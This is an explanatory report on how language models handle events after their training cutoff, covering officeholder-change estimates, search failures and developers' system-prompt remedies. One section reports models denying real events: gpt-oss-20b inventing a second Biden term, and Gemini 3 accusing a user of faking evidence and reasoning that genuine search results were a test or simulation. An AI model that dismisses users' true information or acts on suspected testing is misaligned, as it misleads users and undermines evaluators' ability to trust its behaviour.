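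Adding a date can also change answers for reasons unrelated to time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked nine models questions whose answers do not depend on the date, and varied only the date in the system prompt, across all of 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. These differences look large because they compare the extremes of a whole year, and no date was consistently better than another. Rewording the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as changing the date did in the one model where they compared the two. If a model switches its answer from Scholz to Merz after a developer adds a date, the switch alone does not show that it reasoned about elapsed time. An evaluator would have to check that several later dates produce the same switch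 and that earlier dates do not.

### The chance that an officeholder has left

How much doubt is right? Suppose a model remembers an officeholder from June 2024 and people hold the office for four years on average. The simplest assumption is a constant rate of departure, under which the holder is as likely to leave in one month as in the next. An average of four years means a rate of one quarter per year, and the probability that the holder has left after *t* years is

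1 − exp(−*t*/4).

By December 2026, *t* is 2.5, and the estimated probability that the remembered name is wrong is 1 − exp(−0.625), or about 46%.

A constant rate is wrong when an election is scheduled. For a US president remembered from June 2024, the formula gives a 12% chance of having left office by December 2024 and 15% by February 2025. But the president was unlikely to leave before the term ended on 20 January 2025. The probability then rose to about one half for anyone who had thought the race even in June. A slightly later cutoff would have changed the estimate, because Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July 2024 and was then certain to leave by January.

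The formula's estimate can also be too high. From March 2025 to December 2026, it gives a 35% chance that the US president has changed. No presidential term ended in those 21 months, so only death, resignation or removal could have brought a new president. Nine presidents have died in office or resigned since 1789, about one every 26 years, which puts the chance at about 7%.

A better estimate separates the two kinds of departure:

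P(left) = 1 − exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Here *h* is the yearly rate of unscheduled departures, and each *p* is the chance that the holder left at a given scheduled end of term between the cutoff and today. For the president remembered from June 2024, with *h* = 1/26, *t* = 2.5 and a single *p* of 0.5, the chance of having left office is 55%. If a term limit bars the president from running again, *p* is 1 and the departure is certain.

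To answer well, a model needs to recall that a term has ended or an election was due, but it does not need to do this arithmetic. Text from before the cutoff usually contains the schedule. Parliamentary systems are less predictable because elections can come early. A model with a June 2024 cutoff could have learned that Germany would vote by autumn 2025, but not that the vote would come in February.

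### Predicting how long facts last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, built this kind of estimate into the question-answering systems of the time. The systems had learned answers that were correct in 2018, and Zhang and Choi tested them on 322 questions against the correct answers for 2021. About half of the answers had changed, and one system, T5, fell from 36% to 17% accuracy. T5's confidence stayed the same because neither the system nor the questions had changed, so it presented many outdated answers as reliable.

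Zhang and Choi trained a separate model to predict how long each fact would stay true. They then adjusted the system's confidence in an answer, *c*, to

*c* × P(*d* ≥ *m*),

where *d* is how long the fact lasts and *m* is the time since the training data. If the model gives a fact a 54% chance of lasting at least two and a half years, a confidence of 90% falls to 49% after that time.

This cut the average gap between T5's confidence and its accuracy from 27 percentage points to 13. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer cut it to 18, so most of the improvement came from treating all the answers as old, and a smaller part from distinguishing lasting facts from short-lived ones. The adjustment did not correct any answers, but a system could use it to decide when to look for newer information. Zhang and Choi tried running a search whenever a fact had at least a 50% chance of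 having changed. The officeholder in the example above, at 46%, would fall just below that threshold.

Zhang and Choi's method does not account for when a fact became true. Biden took office in January 2021, so at a June 2024 cutoff his term had seven months left. They also tried a version that predicts a single duration and keeps full confidence until that much time has passed since the cutoff. With a predicted duration of four years, this version would keep full confidence in "Biden" until June 2028. They acknowledge the simplification and leave changes at regular intervals to future work. About 65% of the predictions also fell within three years of the true duration, which is a wide margin for a four-year presidential term.

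For comparison, GPT-4 received the same questions and could decline to answer. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. It therefore avoided outdated answers mainly by answering few questions.

Later work has approached the problem by classifying questions. Annotators for *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) labelled questions "evergreen" if their answers were unlikely to change. They gave this label to most questions about past events and dates, but not to "Who is the president?" A model can use such labels to recognise when its answer needs a date or a search, but the label is the same whether the model's information comes from a month before an inauguration or a month after.

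### Tests of chronological reasoning

To reason about elapsed terms, a model must put events in order and compare periods. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested these skills with US presidents. They first checked that a model knew the year in which each president took office, then gave it shuffled names to sort. GPT-4.1 sorted 87% of five-name lists perfectly, 36% of ten-name lists and none of the lists of thirty or more. Most of the names were still in roughly the right order, but the model left some out and added presidents not on the list.

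Extra reasoning removed these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort sorted lists of every length perfectly. When asked to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them, Claude chose the right set in 2 of 100 attempts without extended thinking and 98 of 100 with it.

In another task, GPT-4.1 had to judge whether two or more presidents had been alive at the same time. In batches where the right answer was always yes, its accuracy was 87–91% for pairs of presidents but 62–66% for groups of four. It also accepted that Barack Obama could have used generative AI while president.

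These tasks are easier than answering a question about who holds an office, because all the relevant facts lie in the past and the model has already shown that it knows them. To answer an officeholder question, a model with an old cutoff has to infer that something may have happened after its information ends. The researchers also left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, the two presidents for whom "former" and "current" are easiest to confuse, because their separate terms make their place in a single list ambiguous. A model can also have the skill without using it, as when GPT-6 reasoned with today's date in its system prompt and still gave the old provinces.

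High scores on broader tests of temporal reasoning are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Many of these tests use self-contained problems, such as the date arithmetic and time-zone conversions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found that scores on current tests depend mainly on knowledge rather than on quantitative or logical reasoning. They found little evidence of a general ability that carries over from one test to another.

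*Before You Continue* (2026) tests safety advice in a way that is closer to everyday use. The user's latest request does not mention time, so the model has to notice that a time given earlier in the conversation should change its advice. "Who is the chancellor?" poses the same problem when the date appears only in the system prompt. An evaluator could ask this question with the prompt dated shortly before a scheduled election and again with it dated a few months after, and check whether the model becomes less certain of the name it remembers.

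## Why do models deny changes of power, and how do developers respond?

A model whose knowledge ends before a handover should reply that it doesn't know whether the office has changed hands. Some models have instead denied the change. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered that Joe Biden had a second term. According to one developer, earlier Claude models would deny that Donald Trump was president. Google's Gemini 3 disputed that the year was 2025. A knowledge gap explains why a model has no record of an event, but not why it concludes that the event didn't happen.

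### When a missing record is evidence

A model is often right to reject a claim because its training text has no record of the event. If a user claims that a woman named Anna Lindner was chancellor of Germany in 1995, a model with no record of her should reject the claim, because many pages would have mentioned a real chancellor. This reasoning fails when the claimed event falls after the training cutoff, because the training text would contain no record of it whether or not it happened.

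Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has no record of a change of power and a user claims that it took place. The odds that it did are

prior odds × *r* × *c*.

The prior odds express how likely the change was before considering either piece of evidence. The factor *r* is the probability that the model has no record if the change happened, divided by the probability that it has none if the change didn't happen. The factor *c* is the corresponding ratio for the user's claim, so it is large if people mostly make such claims when they are true. Multiplying the two factors assumes that they are independent.

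The following numbers are invented. They assume even prior odds, as before a close election.

| Situation | *r* | *c* | Probability that the change happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long before the cutoff | 0.001 | 9 | 1% |
| In the thinly covered months just before the cutoff | 0.1 | 9 | 47% |
| After the cutoff | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| After the cutoff, with the claim treated as likely misinformation | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

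If the claimed change happened long before the cutoff, the model is right to deny it. The user is probably right about a change after the cutoff, and a model would deny it only if it treated its lack of a record as evidence against the claim. In the last row, the model allows for its cutoff but still denies the change because it distrusts the user. Language models don't carry out this calculation, but it separates two mistakes that both lead to denial.

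### A second term for Biden

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025. The Register, a technology news site, asked gpt-oss-20b about the 2024 election. According to the excerpts in Briefly's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president*, the model answered that Biden had won, that the official counts confirmed the result, and that he was still president as of August 2025.

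OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, a month earlier than the date Pęzik and colleagues used for the larger model. Biden was still running for re-election that month, so if the stated cutoff is right, the training text covered neither Harris's presidential campaign nor the election result.

The answer therefore combines a stale fact, Biden's presidency, with a confabulation, his victory in 2024. The stale fact may have led to the confabulation. The model very likely took "August 2025" from its input, since its training text ended 14 months earlier. The US president in August 2025 would normally be the winner of the 2024 election, so a model that combined this date with outdated information that Biden was president would infer that he had won a second term.

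If that conjecture is right, supplying the date made the answer worse, because the model extended the old fact by a year and invented an election victory to support it, rather than treating the fact as possibly outdated. An evaluator could test this by asking the same question many times with and without a date in the input, and checking whether the model invents a Biden victory less often without one.

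Judging by its other answers, the model probably had not learned a fixed false account of the election. Some attempts produced refusals, and others produced warnings that the election took place after the model's cutoff. The model also named a nonexistent candidate as the winner. Answers that vary this much look like guesses, and the warnings show that the model could give an appropriate reply.

Briefly also reports that the model responded to some attempts at correction with a refusal. This is weaker evidence of a settled false claim than it seems. Once a model has written that Biden won, that sentence becomes part of the input for its next reply, and the model is more likely to agree with it than to retract it. An evaluator has to start new conversations to find out whether the claim persists.

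The Register could not reproduce the error on gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI states the same cutoff for both models, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the difference. Their difference in size is a more likely reason. The smaller model has 20.9 billion weights and the larger has 116.8 billion, and OpenAI attributes the smaller one's weaker results on knowledge-related tasks to its size.

But failing to reproduce an error in a few attempts is weak evidence that a model doesn't make it. If the larger model made this mistake in one conversation out of ten, ten attempts would miss it 35% of the time. The larger model also guessed about later events in the tests by Pęzik and colleagues. *The Memo* (2025), a newsletter about AI, reports hallucination rates for the model of 78% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 49% on PersonQA, which contains questions about people.

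### Claude and the election of 2020

In the second case, a user's claim is true but resembles a well-known falsehood. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its apps. The prompt for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, included the fact that Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. The prompt for Opus 4.7, released in April, did not.

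In Willison's account, Anthropic had needed the sentence because Claude would otherwise deny that Trump was president. He thinks the denials happened because the model's knowledge ended too early, combined with its having correctly learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 no longer needed the sentence because its reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

The two could combine. Between November 2020 and November 2024, many people who wrote about a Trump victory over the Democrats were reporting that the claim was false. A model trained mostly on such text could respond to "Trump won the election" with the usual correction, even when the user means a later election. In the formula, the model gives the claim a *c* below 1, which would be right for the 2020 election.

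Willison presents no test of this explanation, and Anthropic gives no reason for including the same facts in its prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. The dates offer some evidence, however. Anthropic says the model's knowledge is reliable through the end of January 2025, almost three months after the election and eleven days after the inauguration, so the model should have been able to state both facts without the prompt.

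Anthropic most likely added the facts because it did not trust the model's stored knowledge of its last few months, where training text is thin. This supports the first half of Willison's account. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because Anthropic might have added the facts only as a precaution, since many people ask the question and a wrong answer would be embarrassing. Anthropic's removal of the sentence from the Opus 4.7 prompt doesn't settle the matter either, because a year of additional text about Trump's second term would both fill a gap in the model's knowledge and outweigh the older reports of a false claim.

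A better test would remove the system prompt and compare a model's answers about several changes of power that are missing from its training data. If the 2020 claims cause the denials, the model should deny Trump's 2024 victory more often than Merz's election. It should also deny Trump's victory less often when the user mentions that he beat Kamala Harris, since that detail rules out the 2020 election.

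Some errors of this kind have nothing to do with Trump's claims. In January 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) described an exchange with ChatGPT 5.2. Earp had just read in the *New York Times* about the Nobel Peace Prize awarded to María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, and asked ChatGPT why she had received it. ChatGPT maintained what he calls a demonstrably false claim about recent history. A past falsehood about the same person may make denial more likely, but models can evidently persist in errors about recent events without one.

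### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, tried Gemini 3 shortly before its release in November 2025. The review *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* includes his account. Gemini kept denying that the year was 2025 and suggesting that Karpathy was tricking it. When he supplied articles and images from that year, it accused him of faking them with AI and cited small details in the thumbnails as proof.

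Karpathy then noticed that he had left Google Search off. Once he turned it on, Gemini ran a search and corrected its answer to match what he had said.

The exchange shows why more evidence can fail to correct a model. Each article should make it more probable that the year is 2025, to the extent that the article is more likely to exist in a real 2025 than as a forgery. If the model assigns both the same probability, the article has no effect, and a hundred articles are no more persuasive than one. Gemini appears to have treated material from the user this way, but not the pages it found through its own search.

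However, one conversation cannot establish that the source made the difference. Search may have returned more or clearer material than Karpathy provided. He also thought that Google had given him an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, it could explain why the model rejected 2025, and the model's answers would be weaker evidence about its stored knowledge.

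The problem continued after the early version. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before its answers. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the US Department of War, but its reasoning treated search results about a second Trump term, with JD Vance as vice president, as possible satire or an alternate reality. For another question about the vice president, the reasoning described the search results as probably simulated and the question as a test of how the model handled invented future events. It then planned to answer as if the results were real.

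Google gives January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, so the model's knowledge should include Trump's election victory. But like Haiku 4.5, it seems unable to use its knowledge confidently all the way up to the stated date.

Models may suspect a test because developers train and evaluate them on many artificial tasks, some with made-up documents and dates. A model may learn from these tasks that a surprising document is more likely to come from an exercise than from the news. The displayed reasoning fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that Google's training caused the habit. That reasoning is also an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. The model may have already found the news implausible and used the suspicion of a test to justify dismissing it.

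Models' general tendency to answer even when they lack the information may have contributed. The same review reports results from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models tested, at 53%. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro therefore gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions. A model that seldom declines will tend to give a definite yes or no even when it has no record of an event. These models date from late 2025, and the benchmark did not directly test whether models deny recent events.

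The three explanations predict different patterns of error. If a model treats an event's absence from its training data as evidence that it didn't happen, it should deny events after its cutoff in any field, and reminding it of the cutoff should reduce the denials. If it is cautious about misinformation, it should deny events mainly on subjects with a history of false claims. If it suspects a test, the suspicion should appear when the input contains dates or documents from after the cutoff, and adding more of them may strengthen it. The published anecdotes differ in several of these conditions at once, but an evaluator could vary them separately.

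Correct final answers can also hide the problem. Someone who read only Gemini's answer about the Department of War would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the doubts in the model's reasoning used time and computation but didn't appear in the answer. With search off, as in Karpathy's conversation, the model gave similar doubts as its answer.

### How Anthropic instructs Claude

Anthropic tries to stop its models from denying changes of power mainly by using its apps' system prompts. These prompts give an older and a newer model different amounts of help.

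| | Claude Haiku 4.5, 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated end of reliable knowledge | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| Facts about the 2024 election | Included | Not included |
| Notice about export controls in June 2026 | Included | Not included |
| Later claims that the model can't verify | Neither agree nor deny | Neither confirm nor deny |
| Current officeholders | Latest known information, a warning, and a pointer to search | Latest known information, a warning, and a pointer to search |

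The common rule is meant to keep models from treating "no record" as "did not happen". For events that may fall after the cutoff, Anthropic has Claude explain that it often can't know either way. The Fable 5.1 prompt adds that Claude should admit ignorance instead of guessing when it has no real basis for a name, figure or fact. That kind of instruction addresses both the denials and gpt-oss-20b's error of filling a gap with an invented result.

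The notice about export controls covers a single event in more detail. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Haiku 4.5 was trained too early to learn of these events, so without the notice it might well have told a user that the suspension never happened.

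Anthropic therefore gives Claude the dates and explains that the model knows about these events only from the notice. It tells Claude to confirm the events if asked, and explicitly not to deny the suspension. It also tells Claude that things may have changed since, and to check for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) found the same notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 in August and thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls.

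The notice is the clearest evidence from Anthropic that it regards denial as a risk. It doesn't show whether, or how often, Claude denied the suspension before the notice was added, because a company may write such an instruction either after seeing an error or in expectation of one.

The notice is also better designed than the facts about the election. It includes dated events, the reason the model has no memory of them, and a warning that the information may become outdated. The election facts include the dated statement that Trump took office on 20 January 2025, but they also include the statement that he is the current president, with no date to show Claude when someone last checked it.

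Fable 5.1 has neither insertion, presumably because Anthropic expects its stored knowledge to cover both subjects. That coverage is less certain for the export controls, because the government lifted them on the last day of the model's stated coverage and access returned a day later. The model could have learned of the suspension but not the restoration. If a user then asks with search off whether Fable 5 is available, it could give an outdated answer about its own developer's products. The safeguard against this error would be Anthropic's general instruction to warn that such information may be outdated.

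### What other developers disclose

Outsiders can examine these choices because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps. In April 2026, Willison called it the only major AI lab that does so. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools that the model can use. Those descriptions can affect when the model searches the web, which matters more for a question about a current officeholder than most of the published wording.

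The lack of disclosure makes it hard to diagnose other companies' errors. When Google's AI Mode declined in October 2026 to name the winner of the 2020 election, Google blamed a "technology gap" (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Molloy (2026) objected in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside Google could check this explanation. A missing answer can come from the model, from an instruction or from a separate filter, and users see the same output in each case.

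OpenAI discloses the cutoff of its open-weight models and the tools it trained them to use. One is a browsing tool, which OpenAI describes as a way to fetch information from after the cutoff. But OpenAI also trained the models to work without tools, and whoever runs gpt-oss-20b decides whether to connect the browser.

OpenAI also can't correct copies of its models after people download them, whereas Anthropic can update its own apps by editing their prompt. The people who run the downloaded models have to add the missing facts themselves. The system message is a natural place for them, since OpenAI trained the models to give it priority over developers' and users' messages, with tool output last. However, that ranking is for conflicting instructions, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will use a fact in the system message over one it learned in training. The results on Vietnamese provinces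 showed that a date in the system message can have little effect.

A company can also stop the model from answering at all. Around the 2024 US election, OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people who asked about the results to the Associated Press and Reuters. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* reports two million such queries. In the month before the vote, OpenAI also sent about a million questions on how to vote to CanIVote.org, an official website.

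Redirecting questions works well for an event on a known date, when the answer changes by the hour and reliable sources are easy to name. It would not have helped with Scholz and Merz once news coverage had moved on. A developer would have to keep redirecting questions about every office that might have changed hands since the model's cutoff, including those that changed without warning.

### The cost of each remedy

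Inserting a fact is the most direct remedy and gives the user an actual answer, but the fact can become outdated. "Trump is the current president" will become false on 20 January 2029 at the latest. If nobody updates the sentence, it will be a worse source of error than old training text, because the model receives it as a current instruction alongside today's date.

Anthropic can limit this risk in its own apps. It published new versions of the Haiku 4.5 prompt on 23 October and 9 November 2026, so it could replace an outdated name within days. A programmer who copied the prompt into other software would have to notice the change. A dated sentence, such as "As of 9 November 2026, Donald Trump is president", is safer because it lets the model work out how old the information is.

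Facts inserted into the prompt also cover only the offices the developer thinks of, and they complicate testing. An evaluator who asks Haiku 4.5 about Trump in Anthropic's app may be measuring whether the model can read its prompt. To test its stored knowledge, the evaluator has to use the model without that prompt.

Warnings cover every office, but the same warning can be far too strong in one case and too weak in another. If a user asks about an officeholder in December 2026 with search off, Fable 5.1's knowledge is about five months old and Haiku 4.5's is 22 months old. No US presidential term ends in those five months, and at the historical rate of deaths and resignations, the chance that the president has changed is below 2%. For an office whose holders leave at a constant rate after four years on average, Haiku 4.5 has a 37% chance of naming the wrong person.

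If users get the same warning about possible changes in both cases, they can't tell these risks apart and may learn to ignore it. Anthropic asks Claude to mention the cutoff only when relevant, which should reduce needless warnings. A more useful warning would give the reason for doubt, such as an election due after the model's information ended. Declining to answer whenever a fact might have changed would be worse. GPT-4 did roughly this in Zhang and Choi's test, and it withheld most of the answers that were still correct.

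A model that neither confirms nor denies a claim avoids false denials, but it also fails to confirm true claims. A user might tell Haiku 4.5, with search off, that Merz became chancellor in May 2025. Under Anthropic's rule, the model should not agree, although the claim is true and may be in its training data, which runs to July. If another user falsely claims that Robert Habeck became chancellor, the model should give the same neutral reply. A user who has just watched Merz give a speech as chancellor may take that reply as doubt about a plain fact.

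The rule doesn't have to produce identical answers, though. A model can leave a claim unconfirmed and still explain how well it fits what was known earlier. Haiku 4.5 could add that Merz's party was leading the polls in January 2025, with an election due in February, and that Habeck's party, the Greens, was far behind.

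## Why does web search not always correct a stale answer?

With search, a model can look up a user's claim about Merz instead of leaving it unconfirmed. The answer can still be stale if the system doesn't search, if it finds no current page, or if the model relies on its stored knowledge or an older page rather than the current one. Even a model that gives the new name may not use it in the rest of its answer.

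### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the technology magazine Wired asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both an invasion and the capture, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

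Perplexity also denied the invasion and suggested that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation. It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true. The Tow Center therefore calls the answer technically accurate, but the date applied only to the statement about the presidency, and the undated denial of the invasion was false.

Wired described such answers as expected behaviour, because a model has no information from after its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. The Tow Center disagreed. When it gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search, not old training data. It argued in CJR that companies advertise search as the feature that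 keeps answers current, so failing to use it for a plain question about the news is a product defect. It also objected that Wired's view makes users responsible for a process they cannot see or control.

Wired's description fits a language model without tools, while the Tow Center's fits the product people use. The model had no record of the capture because its training data ended in 2024, but OpenAI added search to fill such gaps.

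The Tow Center's explanation of the error is less certain than its judgement of the product. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also retried the question. He reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT no longer made the mistake a couple of hours later, and that Claude and Google's assistant had not made it. Marcus took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched the problem. If he is right, the Tow Center's later test shows a repaired system rather than an inconsistent one. However, his only evidence of a patch is the changed answer, which growing news coverage or chance could also explain.

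Searching may not have been enough either. The Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) reported on 5 January that ChatGPT had used news articles about the capture but presented them as speculative and rejected the question's premise. Perplexity confirmed the capture in the same test.

A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation for the company's error, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it. This is an example of routing, the automated choice of the model and tools that handle a question. If the explanation is right, such errors are especially likely with surprising news, because a true report that a foreign army has seized a president looks much like a hoax.

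### How often models search

Some developers test whether their models search when they should. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test using over 200 prompts about the US midterm elections, each with three variations, for a total of over 600. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But the test measured only whether a search started, not whether the results were current or the answers correct.

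The three midterm questions that Anthropic published all include the year 2026, and one also includes the word "current". Such time cues make a search more likely, according to *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), which tested models on 200 questions about news from November 2025. It scored each model from −1 to 1, adding points for searching and then answering correctly, and subtracting points for most answers without a search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a time cue, such as a year or "recent", but only 0.57–0.58 on questions without one. The score also depends on accuracy, so part of the drop may be because the questions without a cue were harder. Still, "Who is the chancellor?" has no time cue except its present tense, so Claude may search for it less often than for Anthropic's questions.

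GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions, while Mistral Small searched for only 20%. When Mistral Small searched, it was right in 38 of 39 cases, so its main problem was that it searched too rarely. Both Mistral Small and Grok had an instruction to search only for current or obscure information, so that instruction alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread in newer models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of 1,000 user prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of the same prompts. The researchers then swapped the search instructions of several OpenAI models, using leaked copies of their system prompts. o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634 when given GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, and GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 instead of 140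 when given o4-mini's. Developers can therefore change how often a model searches by changing its instructions, but most of the difference seems to come from the models themselves.

More searching does not always produce better answers. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat used search, it raised the model's average factuality rating from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5. Sonnet 4.6, which searched far more often, averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. Another language model assigned these ratings, which were within one point of human ratings only about two thirds of the time, so the small difference for Sonnet means little.

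### Finding a current page

A model can search and still miss the new fact. The latest version of Kale's *Look It Up* (2025) reports August 2026 tests of two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched for 87.5–93.9% of the questions but answered only 61–71% correctly. Even for GPT-5, the most accurate of the four, at least 16% of all answers were wrong despite a search.

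When Kale instead supplied results from a separate Google search pipeline, the same models answered 85–91% of the questions correctly. The facts were therefore available online, and the models could usually use them. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly worded queries and poor choices of source. The tests allowed at most two searches per question, so a model had little chance to recover from a bad first query.

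Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) give an example of a bad query in *Retrieved but Not Read*. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's own website for Chriss's name and title, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that he was, citing an outdated article on the company's site.

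A query that contains the former officeholder's name tends to return pages from that person's time in office. A user who asks "Is Olaf Scholz still chancellor?" could lead a model to search with the old name. Searching for the office without the name would be safer. Restricting the search to an official site does not solve the problem, because organisations leave old announcements online.

Search engines can also rank old pages above new ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a search engine that held current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles, and tested it with questions whose answers had changed. The top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. Favoring new pages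 can exclude the right answer, presumably because a page can still be correct months after its last edit. Old and new versions of one article are nearly identical, so they may be harder for a search engine to tell apart than pages on the open web.

The model also has to read what the search finds. A search result usually includes a short extract from the page, called a snippet, and the model can answer from it or open the page. Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same ten results for each of 223 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026. Answers were stale 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. The gap may partly reflect differences between the models, because the least accurate one was also the most likely to rely on snippets.

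A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading the page matters. Models checked 50 outdated claims about sports. When Google's gemma-4-31b had to find the right Wikipedia page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the claims, and it had opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the same page was already in its input, it accepted none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b accepted 11 of 47 claims when it had to find the page and 1 of 50 when it was given the page.

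Most answers in the study were right, and with search on, the models answered 86–95% of plain questions correctly. The researchers usually required a final line with a verdict. This requirement made Luna less likely to confirm false claims, so errors may be more common in ordinary conversation.

### Weighing the page against memory

The small model qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the correct page in its input. Walters and colleagues estimated which answer each of the model's layers favoured. In the failed cases, the player's new club led early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last ones. The evidence had some effect, but not enough to change the answer. However, the prompts for this analysis also contained a list of facts that named the old club, so the experiment can't show how strong the stored knowledge was on its own.

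A model can also make the opposite error and trust an outdated page too much. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which medical advice, law, software or platform rules had changed. They picked the questions that a model answered correctly from stored knowledge, then added one genuine but outdated document. A Llama model then got 30% of these questions wrong, and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Earlier research, including the 2024 benchmark ClashEval by Wu, Wu and Zou, had shown that false documents can override correct answers, and the new results show that documents that were once right can too.

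Search can create a stale answer about who holds an office. A model with a June 2026 cutoff could name Merz as Germany's chancellor from memory, then switch to Scholz after a search returns an article from 2024. Asking the same question with search off would show whether the search caused the error.

A search often returns both old and new pages. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B one current passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93% of questions correctly. Adding an outdated passage cut this to 81% and raised the share of wrong answers from 4% to 15%. The order of the passages also mattered, even though each had a date and the prompt included an instruction to prefer the newest information. With just one current and one outdated passage, Llama was right 90% of the time when the newer one came first and 75% when it came last. A small Qwen model did better with the newer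 passage last (70%) than first (42%).

Newer models seem to handle outdated pages better. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 144 difficult questions with different sets of documents.

| Documents in the input | GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only those needed for the answer | 71% |
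| With outdated documents added | 65% |
| With outdated and off-target documents | 56% |
| With redated old and fabricated documents as well | 43% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34% |

The off-target documents answered a similar question, such as one about the United States when the user had asked about the whole world. Many were newer than the correct source, so choosing the latest page no longer worked. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, so the models do use page dates. Using dates helps only when they are accurate. If a website republishes a 2024 article about Chancellor Scholz with a 2026 date, relying on that date will favor the wrong name.

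An accurate publication date may not be enough either. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document twice and changed only the supposed date of the question, from one when the document was still valid to one when it was not. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also included the date the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. A page that gives the end of Scholz's term should therefore help more than an old news article with a clear publication date.

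### Using the new name in the rest of the answer

A model can find the right name and still give a partly stale answer. Suppose a user asks in June 2025 who the German chancellor is and which parties are in government. The model finds Merz through search, then adds from memory that the Greens are in the coalition. The Greens left government when Merz replaced Scholz. A test that checks only the chancellor's name would mark this answer correct.

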